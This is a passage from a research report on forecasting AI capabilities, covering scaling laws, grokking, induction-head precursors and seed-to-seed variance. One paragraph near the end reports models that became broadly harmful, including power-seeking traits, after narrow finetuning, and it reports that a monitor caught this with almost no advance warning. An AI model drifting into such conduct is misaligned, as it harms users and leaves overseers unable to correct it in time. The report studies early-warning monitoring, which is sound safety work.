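Lourie, Cho and colleagues also rely on the match between loss and ability that Du and colleagues found across model sizes. The match holds across designs and settings too if the training data stay the same. Lourie's team says that it breaks down when the data change, and developers change their data often. A company can use the match to choose the cheaper of two designs without predicting any particular ability, but it is less helpful for predicting what will happen at a loss that no model has reached.

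Ge and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly by training two series of models on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal computing power, the two series got different scores on tests of common sense and reasoning. To account for this, the team trained a program to give more weight to the words most relevant to a given skill, then used the weighted loss to predict scores. They fitted their method on smaller models and tested it on larger ones, using more than 50 open models in all. They report a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points.

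In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how well loss measures a model's abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

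Kaplan's figures include several OpenAI models, which Anthropic had rated on its own index of overall capability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, report these:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
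| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, but o1 and o3, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning, were more capable. A forecaster who used computing power to predict loss, and then loss to predict scores, would have ranked them in the wrong order. Outsiders also cannot compare losses across companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code.

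The gap also grows over time. Ivanov (2026) studied open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of overall capability rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). About half of the progress would therefore have continued if loss had stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of closed models. Forecasting capabilities from pretraining loss also requires forecasting what later training will add, and there is much less evidence for that.

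### Predictors that learn from past training runs

Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how scores tend to develop, instead of looking for one formula that fits every task. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs and 66 tasks. Its inputs are a model's scores so far and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 separate pieces of text, which are not averaged into a single loss.

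On new runs, the network's predictions were wrong by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve, even though the team gave the curve an advantage by supplying each model's true future loss. The network also did better on tasks it had never seen and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, though the largest it had trained on had 1 billion. Its stated uncertainty was nearly right, with 77.6% of the results falling in the ranges that should have contained 80%.

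Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier scaling laws failed because they used rigid formulas, not because prediction has a fundamental limit. Their results support this for ordinary tests. But their network needs scores from the first 20% of the run it is predicting, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start that run. The tests were also fairly easy to forecast. On ten standard ones, someone who always guessed the average score would have been wrong by only about 2 to 9 points, so a low average error is weak evidence that the method would catch a rare, dramatic jump. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, where the model picks from a set of answers, and the team warns that results may differ on tasks where a model has to produce its own work.

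### From benchmarks to dangerous abilities

A cyberattack or a weapons project requires long, open-ended work, but researchers have mostly tested these methods on short questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that nobody had tried the earlier scaling-law methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. The only forecast Snell and colleagues could not check was the one for APPS, which comes closest to a dangerous skill such as writing attack code.

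Public data offer little help in predicting how large models will perform on long tasks from the results of smaller ones. In Costa's audit, all 35 open-weight models have an estimate of training compute, but none has a METR time horizon, and the 26 systems that do have one are all closed. The best-known record of AI performance on long tasks therefore leaves out the small models that outsiders can study most easily.

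The record also depends heavily on one organisation, METR, which produced 73% of the quantitative results that Costa counted. If METR's tasks or methods are biased, dozens of its measurements will share the bias. Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an older and a newer version of its task set. He estimated that a tenfold increase in time horizon on the old version corresponds to about a sixteenfold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series without correcting for this could mistake a change in the test for faster progress.

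Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. He asks forecasters to fix the target, test version, tools and computing budget, explain how they handle missing data, and set the backtest rules in advance. He also notes that companies' private records may be much fuller than the public record. So a dangerous ability that outsiders can't forecast may be at Grade 3, where public trends don't help, but not at Grade 2, where nothing knowable before training would help.

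A company applying the method of Snell and colleagues to a dangerous ability would have to collect examples of the dangerous task and train models to perform it. This is itself hazardous, though less so with weak models under tight security. The alternative is to forecast from harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. But if reducing the number of answer options can change the trend on CommonsenseQA, the company can't assume that a harmless substitute will follow the same trend as the dangerous task.

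Hacking ability is easier to forecast because a computer can grade thousands of attempts on practice targets, which lets forecasters measure very low success rates in small models. In biology, a forecaster plotting a curve through five model sizes would need five trials like RAND's, which took almost a year, and the smaller models might give no measurable help.

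## Abrupt learning during training and its warning signs

A developer who could not forecast an ability from smaller models has another chance to forecast it during training, by saving checkpoints, testing them and looking inside them. Some abilities appear abruptly during a single run, just as others appear abruptly between one model size and the next. If something inside the network changes first, the developer might have time to pause the run or tighten security before the ability appears.

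Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms form during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, argues that it could let developers spot the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene while a model is still learning. So far, most of the evidence comes from small networks learning simple tasks.

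### Abilities that arrive partway through a run

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported an extreme case of delayed learning. The team trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of the division table and tested it on the rest. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving new ones until step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to solve nearly all of them. The team named this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

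On some of the tables, the networks never made the jump. On one, even networks trained on 95% of the table had only memorised their examples when the experiment ended. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, points out that a network with perfect scores on its training examples and poor scores on new ones may be about to grok or may never do so. Premise 4 of the argument for irreducible error describes this situation.

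Language models make a similar jump when they learn to copy earlier patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", a model can use that to predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to a pair of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let it draw on earlier tokens. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each token some information about the one before it. The second, an induction head, uses that information to find what followed the current token last time, and makes the model more likely to predict it again. The two heads must be in different layers, so ordinary one-layer transformers don't develop induction heads.

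Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed suddenly, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For a large model, that is within the first 1–2% of the run. Models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text in the same context window. The team worried that dangerous behaviour could emerge just as abruptly.

### Progress that the score does not show

Parity functions show how a sudden jump in accuracy can have a gradual cause. To learn one, a network has to work out from examples which secret subset of the input bits determines the answer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this problem. Most did little better than guessing for a long time, then quickly reached 100% accuracy.

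The network probably doesn't find the right subset by blind search. If it did, a few runs should succeed early by luck, but when Barak and colleagues ran a small version of the problem a million times, none did. Blind search would make the jump impossible to time. With 50 bits and a secret subset of three, there are 19,600 possibilities. If every step were a fresh random guess, the expected wait after 10,000 failures would be as long as at the start, so the run's history would not help a forecaster.

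They then proved that a simplified network spends almost all its training time at 51% accuracy or less. Suppose its input has three groups of 101 bits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of one secret bit from each group. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. On average, training changes only the weights on the three secret bits. Each of these weights, $w$, grows as

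$\dfrac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \dfrac{1}{1-t}$

where $t$ is the fraction of the total training time that has passed. The resulting accuracy is approximately as follows.

| Training time passed | Weight on each secret bit | $1/w$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 0.20 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 0.05 | 93% |

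At first, the 100 irrelevant bits in each group outweigh the secret one, because their sum is typically about 10 in size and the secret bit contributes only 1. Accuracy therefore hardly changes until $w$ is several times larger. But $1/w$ falls in a straight line from the start, so a forecaster who plotted it could extend the line to predict when the network would solve the problem, even while accuracy was still 50%.

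Real training is noisier. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which can be measured without knowing the secret bits. This measure rose during the plateau, and it behaved differently in networks trained on noise, where there was nothing to learn.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the same kind of hidden progress in grokking. They worked out that a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 turned each number into a rotation around a circle, using waves of five frequencies. At each checkpoint, they removed those frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on its training examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the damage grew while the ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and new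 examples. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with a general method. Its loss on new examples dropped suddenly only afterwards, as training removed the remaining memorised answers.

Nobody could have used this measure to forecast the jump in that run, because the team identified the five frequencies by studying the finished network. Researchers usually obtain such measures from finished networks, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when a jump would happen.

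### From hidden progress to a date

Several researchers have since looked for signals that work without fully understanding the mechanism. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) presents measures that don't require knowledge of the task, though they reveal less about what the network is learning. Some internal measures change too late to help. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking, notes that the overall size of a network's weights usually shifts only at or after the jump, and that measures of the weights' complexity tend to give little warning.

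Xu trains a network briefly from a checkpoint on batch A and then batch B, then repeats this from the same checkpoint in the opposite order. The signal is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights. It rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a nested-bracket task. On a task of translating commands into actions, it gave advance warning in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. A second candidate signal came before grokking on the bracket task and in modular arithmetic but after it on the command task, so a measure that gives warning on two tasks may fail on a third.

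In the slowest runs, Xu's signal appeared within the first 10% of the time to grokking. The forecaster still has to work out when in the remaining 90% the jump will come, which limits the usefulness of such an early warning. Xu estimates this with a formula fitted to earlier runs, but its constants differ from task to task.

For induction heads, researchers can estimate the date before training even starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads begin to form after about

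$U = \dfrac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$

updates, where $B$ is the number of passages the model reads per update and $C$ is the number of tokens in each. With 1,024-token passages, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for batches of 16 and about 780 for batches of 512. Predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the constants to runs that had already taken place, but a developer knows both inputs in advance. The formation of induction heads is therefore abrupt and predictable at once.

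A formula from a simpler setting might not hold for language models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal copying task and found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. But in Aoyama's language models, longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed for induction heads to form.

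### Thirty runs and one precursor

Aoyama's formula predicts the same time for all runs with the same settings, but runs that differ only in their seed gain the ability at somewhat different times. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when each run would gain it. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for the seed, on an artificial language with repeated sequences. He counted the ability as present once repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. All 30 models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

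Howe used previous-token heads, which induction heads need to work, as the warning sign. Howe scored how strongly heads in the first layer attended to the previous token and raised an alarm when the best score reached 0.10. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. Models that triggered it earlier also gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the same order of development, with previous-token heads starting to form one stage before induction heads.

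Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step interval in which the ability should arrive after an alarm. The ability arrived within that interval in all 15 other runs. A forecaster who ignored the precursor would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps to cover the whole group. Howe designed his intervals to be right 90% of the time, and 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with any true rate above about 82%.

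For a stricter test, Howe fixed the rule and recorded it publicly before training any new models. The interval was right on all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition, and on nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. He also trained models that could not gain the ability, because their language had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the rule raised no false alarms on them.

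Howe compared the precursor with a simpler rule that raised an alarm when training loss fell below a set level. He chose the level with hindsight, to give the rule its best chance. The rule's rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps, and its worst alarm came 25 steps late. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the alarms, not on how early they come. If three models gain the ability at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000, alarms 50 steps early put them in the same order as alarms 975 steps early.

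The two rules give different amounts of warning because they detect different events. Loss falls sharply when the model starts to copy, so the loss rule detects a change already under way. The previous-token head forms earlier. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, which he reports was a mistake.

The precursor also appeared before the ability in public checkpoints from three families of language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. After a billion tokens, an OLMo-2 model had the previous-token head but could not yet copy. These checkpoints support this order but can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds. All five Pythia models that Howe examined gained the ability at the same recorded checkpoint.

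### When the warnings failed

In Howe's first language, a previous-token head was useful only for copying by induction, so it formed only in models that could learn induction. He then designed a language to make the precursor rule fail. In this language, the previous token also helped to predict the next one directly, so the head was useful even in models that could never develop induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not form.

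Howe had predicted this failure and prepared a second rule, which required both the precursor and a slight improvement in copying at the same test. This rule raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs where the ability formed, its warnings came in the same order as the jumps, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. A slight improvement in copying, used as the only signal, caused temporary false alarms in two of those ten runs, and in the first language its timing had almost no correlation with the date of the jump. Howe could design the combined rule because he knew what the head did and why a model might develop it for another purpose.

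The 300-step interval also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap between precursor and ability 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. Either change would stretch a gap of 975 steps to more than 2,200, far outside the interval. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the ability, typically about 84%. He replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and the ability appeared within it in all five runs of a new blind test.

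The proportional rule is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts that the ability will appear between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. That interval is more than four times as wide as the original, and nearly as wide as the full range of steps at which the ability appeared in the first 30 runs. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

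Howe had less success forecasting grokking. He used 466 training runs, in which either transformers learned modular arithmetic or simpler networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking. But its warnings failed when Howe altered the training method in ways that kept the size of the weights in an unusual range. These changes disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms under normal training.

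Alarm thresholds fitted to the arithmetic runs didn't work on the digits, or vice versa. On one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because networks that were blocked from generalising showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to succeed. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed when Howe tested it on new runs. It had mostly been detecting his changes to the training method.

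The most robust rule for predicting grokking again relied on knowledge of the mechanism. Howe combined a measure of what the network had learned with a condition, from earlier research, on the weight sizes at which the network can generalise. Under the altered training, this rule still gave 12,400 steps of warning, or 53% of the delay.

### Whether an abrupt change has to be a surprise

Forecasters may still be able to predict the date of a jump while the score is flat if they have other evidence. In the parity problem, they can calculate the date from one of the network's weights while accuracy is still 50%. For induction heads, they can estimate the date from the training settings and use the precursor to narrow the estimate for each run. Uncertainty about these dates is mechanism-reducible, so an abrupt jump does not by itself establish premise 5.

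A defender of premise 5 can reply that in all these cases the researchers already knew which ability to expect and how it worked. Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads, and the previous-token heads they depend on, four years before Howe used them. Howe accepts that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor. To apply his method, a developer needs a test for the ability, a circuit that forms before it, several comparable runs for calibration, and runs in which the ability cannot form. A company training its largest model usually has only one run, and none in which the ability is blocked. It could learn the mechanism from an earlier model that already has the ability, but that would not help with an ability appearing for the first time.

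Induction heads are also unusually easy to detect, because they improve a model's predictions so widely that their formation causes a bump in the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would have only a microscopic effect on that curve. A specialised skill, such as finding one type of security flaw, might be just as hard to see, and nobody has shown that a single circuit forms before such skills appear.

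A monitor can detect harmful behaviour accurately and still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after further training on narrow data, such as bad medical advice. It tracked each model's internal activity along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The monitor missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the danger level only four times. The alarm came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in four, so the median warning time was zero.

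The monitor also transferred poorly to one larger model, where its main version missed every dangerous checkpoint until the team recalibrated it. The experiment concerns models' inclinations rather than their capabilities, but it is still a reason to check how much warning time any proposed early-warning system gives, as well as how often it is right.

Even a reliable precursor may leave little time to respond. If an alarm comes 15% before an ability appears, as in Howe's first experiment, the warning is longer for abilities that appear later in training. Induction heads form in the first 1–2% of a large model's training. In a 90-day run, that is the first day or two, so the warning would be roughly three to seven hours. For an ability that appeared on day 60, the warning would be nine days if the same proportion held, which nobody has tested. Nine days is enough to pause a run and investigate,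 but a developer who needs months to build safeguards would still need a forecast made before training began.

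## Chance differences between identical training runs

All 30 models in Howe's first experiment learned to copy, and the seed affected only when they learned. In other experiments, models with the same size, data and settings gain an ability with some seeds and never gain it with others. This variation between seeds is the best candidate for forecasting error that is literally random.

### Why the results form two groups

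In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, they had the models write each answer backwards and added hints that marked the position of each digit. They trained 200 models at each size, changing only the random seed, and varied the size by adding layers or widening them.

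At many sizes, the scores were bimodal, with one group of models doing well on the longer sums and another doing badly. This is probably because a model can fit sums of up to 35 digits either with a method that works at any length or with one that fails on longer numbers. In a similar counting task, one-layer models scored almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed on longer sequences.

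In a grammar experiment by the same team, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two competing rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English. The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first, so that "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On test sentences where the rules give different answers, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

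### How luck changes the shape of a scaling curve

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so each point on their scaling curve comes from a single random run. Reusing the same seed number at every size doesn't make the runs comparable, because the starting weights it produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those for a large one. Among 250 seeds on the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found some whose scores rose steadily with size and others whose scores jumped.

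The invented numbers below illustrate how this happens. Failed runs score 0%. As size increases, successful runs score somewhat better and a run is more likely to succeed.

| Model size | Chance of success | Series A | Series B | Series C | Average over many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 60% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

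Series A looks smooth, series B looks like a sudden jump, and in series C the ability appears, vanishes and returns. About 2% of researchers who trained one model per size would get series A, 34% would get series B and 10% would get series C. These researchers might draw different conclusions about emergence from the same underlying process.

In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, as it would in a typical single-run curve. The average score, the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score among those runs mostly rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where a group of successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this step as the point where models reach the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. Successful runs became the majority only in larger models.

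The chance of success can also fall as models grow. On the counting task, widening the network lowered the average score over part of the range, even though the successful runs kept improving. A forecaster who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that larger models were worse at counting.

### Clusters under a continuous score

Pass-or-fail scoring could create two groups by splitting a single spread of results. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues took the token in each answer that the model predicted worst and averaged the loss on those tokens over all the test sums. This score changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but the runs still formed two clusters, so a pass-or-fail cut-off can't explain them. The clusters remain because the runs differ in what they have learned, and a model without the general method gives at least one correct digit a low probability.

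The team found similar clusters in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Training such models from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture.

When exam questions made up 10% of the training mixture, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. The distribution of their losses on the exam also had more than one peak. According to a statistical test, such a pattern would appear less than one time in 1,000 if the true distribution had only one peak. Loss on the training text had a single peak, so the clusters were specific to the exam.

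However, the split partly reflected whether the models had learned the answer format. A model that scores near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, is failing to give valid answers. Some models in the better group had learned to choose an option but had little knowledge of the subjects. A developer could probably teach the failing models the format with a little more training. If so, the models differed less in knowledge than in how readily it showed in their answers.

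### Random arrival times in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models that had gone through ordinary pretraining. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In the repetition task, the model reads a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to supply the missing digit. They counted the ability as present if the correct digit was the model's most likely prediction at the end of training, then searched the saved checkpoints to find when the ability first appeared.

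The ability appeared at widely different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models. Some smaller models never gained it, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters solved the task, as did all ten at 410 million. (Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.) The probability of the right digit usually stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so these jumps also appear under a continuous score.

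The team used one prompt per task and found that the same model could solve different prompts for the same task at different times. Part of the scatter in dates may therefore come from the choice of prompt, and a test with many prompts would probably show a more gradual change.

To find out what the models were missing, the team compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one before it. They recorded the later checkpoint's attention patterns, which specify how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Then they gave the earlier checkpoint the same prompt and made some of its attention heads use the recorded patterns. Replacing the patterns in the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the performance difference.

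The earlier checkpoint therefore lacked little besides the right attention patterns. But Pythia's later checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the transplant brought the ability forward by less than 1% of training. The transplant also required patterns from a checkpoint that already had the ability. The experiment helps explain the jump but doesn't provide a forecast.

Larger models succeed more often. Baherwani and colleagues suspect this is because each attention head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern, and larger models have more heads. For illustration, if each head had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed in 48% of models with 32 heads and 98% of models with 200.

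### From seeds to irreducible error

These results support the following argument:

1. Training runs that differ only in their seed can end with or without an ability.
2. Nobody can tell from a seed which result it will give without doing the run.
3. A developer usually makes only one run of its largest model, so it can't average over seeds.
4. Dangerous abilities in the largest models depend on chance in the same way.
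5. Therefore part of the error in forecasting dangerous abilities can't be removed before training.

The experiments on addition, grammar and repetition establish the first premise for small models. The second premise needs more care, because repeating a run exactly from its seed gives the same model.

Fixing the seed often isn't enough to make two runs identical. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Different chips add in different orders, and may even generate different random numbers from the same seed. The team removed these differences and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware and get an identical result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a much larger Chinese model, describes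 training software that also gives repeatable results, with little loss of speed.

Even a repeatable run can be hard to predict, because small differences at the start can have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. The two reliably ended up with different solutions. The same change made later in training had much less effect.

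This makes it unlikely that anyone could work out a large network's final weights by inspecting its starting weights. Its abilities may be easier to predict, since Kwok's team trained the networks until they performed about equally well. None of these experiments tested whether some feature of the starting weights predicts which group a run will end up in. Until someone finds such a feature, the seed's effect is aleatoric for anyone forecasting before training.

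A forecaster can still predict the probability of success. If a run succeeds with probability $p$ and the forecaster states exactly that probability, the expected squared error is

$p(1-p)$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.01 when it is 99%. Chance therefore matters most at sizes where success is neither rare nor nearly certain. The remaining error there is Grade 2, because nothing we could know before training removes it.

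To estimate $p$, a developer can train many small models and measure how the share that succeed changes with size. This can also give an earlier warning than a single run. If 10% of small models gain an ability, training one has a 90% chance of missing it, while training 29 has about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The method fails below the minimum capacity, because no seed succeeds there and so there is no trend to extend.

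### What a developer can learn from one run

Repeated runs are expensive even for fairly small models. *SPICE* (2026) used a single seed for each setting and cites other recent pretraining studies that did the same because of the cost. Developers of the largest models have even more reason to do only one run.

A developer can see how a particular run is turning out by testing its checkpoints. If a 90-day run had as many evenly spaced checkpoints as Pythia, testing each one would reveal a new ability within about 15 hours of its appearance. For some abilities, the developer can also get advance warning for each seed from precursors inside the model, as in Howe's experiments. But a model that fails a test at a late checkpoint may still gain the ability before the run ends.

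van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, who trained most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani's team studied, found two unusual ones among 50. Both were at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and suffered sudden drops in performance. Statistics of their weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. When the team tried to predict final performance from these statistics, however, they needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

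A single run also gives some indication of how much seeds matter. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with about a billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also fluctuated more among the last checkpoints of a single run. They conjecture that this fluctuation sets a minimum error for forecasts made from smaller models. That minimum is small for ordinary benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the school science test, scores at the last 30 checkpoints differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

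That method could miss a bimodal ability. A model in the failing group may score close to zero at every late checkpoint, so researchers could not tell from its scores that another seed would have succeeded.

### Whether frontier models show the same scatter

Several results suggest that chance matters less as models grow. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, all of the Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters scored at least as well as guessing, while the smaller ones split into two groups. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds at each Pythia size. Late in training, predictions from different seeds became more alike again for the larger models but not for the smallest.

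Average scores are also stable in somewhat larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tests. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of the models' final scores was about two percentage points or less on every test for which the team reported it.

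Other evidence points the opposite way. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when they all read the data in the same order. In the grammar experiment, larger models differed more from one another. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently, while six-layer models mostly followed one rule or the other.

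Madaan and colleagues also stopped training their ten models while they were still scoring close to chance on MMLU. A single 13-billion-parameter model, trained for longer, improved suddenly on it after about 800 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as the ten were trained on. The close agreement among the ten models is therefore weak evidence of how far apart ten such jumps would be.

Whether identical training runs produce the same ability depends largely on how hard that ability is for the model. All ten Pythia seeds could repeat a string at 160 million parameters, but Baherwani and colleagues found that most seeds of about that size often couldn't work out which of two people a sentence was referring to. In one of their artificial tasks, a model that learned easily from short inputs made no progress on long ones in 10,000 steps unless the team steered its attention towards the right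 places. Whether a smaller model gains an ability may depend on luck, even if every large model gains it. The same may be true of the largest models and the abilities they can only just learn, which are the ones that forecasters of dangerous capabilities most need to predict.

Chance may have an especially large effect on rare skills. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different random seeds came to make similar predictions for common words, but their predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start. A specialised attack technique might be similarly rare in the training data. But nobody has trained a frontier model dozens of times to test whether such skills vary between runs, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their own results extend beyond elementary abilities and models with under a billion parameters.

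If larger models succeed more often, an unlucky seed will usually delay an ability until a later model. Chance also matters less to a government that watches the whole industry than to a single developer. Suppose five companies each train a model with an independent 30% chance of gaining a dangerous ability. Nobody can predict which model will gain it, but the chance that at least one will is 83%.

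## Dangerous abilities built from weak component skills

A developer who could predict every separate skill of its next model might still fail to foresee what those skills can do together. Composite abilities, which require two or more simpler skills on the same task, are the third route behind premise 3. Each component skill can look harmless in tests while the composite ability scores close to zero, until a modest improvement in the components makes the composite ability work.

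Component skills combine in three ways. Some tasks require every skill at once. To write a funny poem in Welsh about tax law, for example, a model must know Welsh, understand tax law and be able to write humor. Other tasks have stages that each build on the one before, such as designing, building and testing a bridge. A model can also make up for a skill it lacks by using a software tool or another model.

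### When a task requires every skill at once

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) shows with a simple calculation how gradual learning can produce a sudden ability. Suppose a task requires $n$ skills, and at each training step a model has probability $p$ of learning each skill it still lacks.

1. After $t$ steps, the chance that the model still lacks a given skill is $(1-p)^t$.
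2. The chance that it has learned that skill is therefore $1-(1-p)^t$.
3. If the model learns the skills independently and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them is

$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$

With $p = 0.01$ and ten skills, this gives:

| Training steps | Chance of having one given skill | Chance of having all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% |

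Between steps 100 and 300, the chance of having one skill rises by half, but the chance of having all ten rises almost sixtyfold.

The rise is sudden only relative to the wait before it. The chance of having all ten skills goes from 10% to 90% between about steps 157 and 454, which is longer than the same rise takes for one skill (from about step 10 to step 229). But the number of steps only about triples during the ten-skill rise, while it grows more than 20-fold during the one-skill rise. Researchers usually plot training and scale on logarithmic axes, where a threefold change covers a short distance, so the ten-skill rise looks abrupt.

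Requiring more component skills delays an ability surprisingly little. The chance of success reaches 50% after about 69 steps for one skill, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. Okawa and colleagues infer that a model could gain a great many composite abilities in a short time if it keeps learning basic skills.

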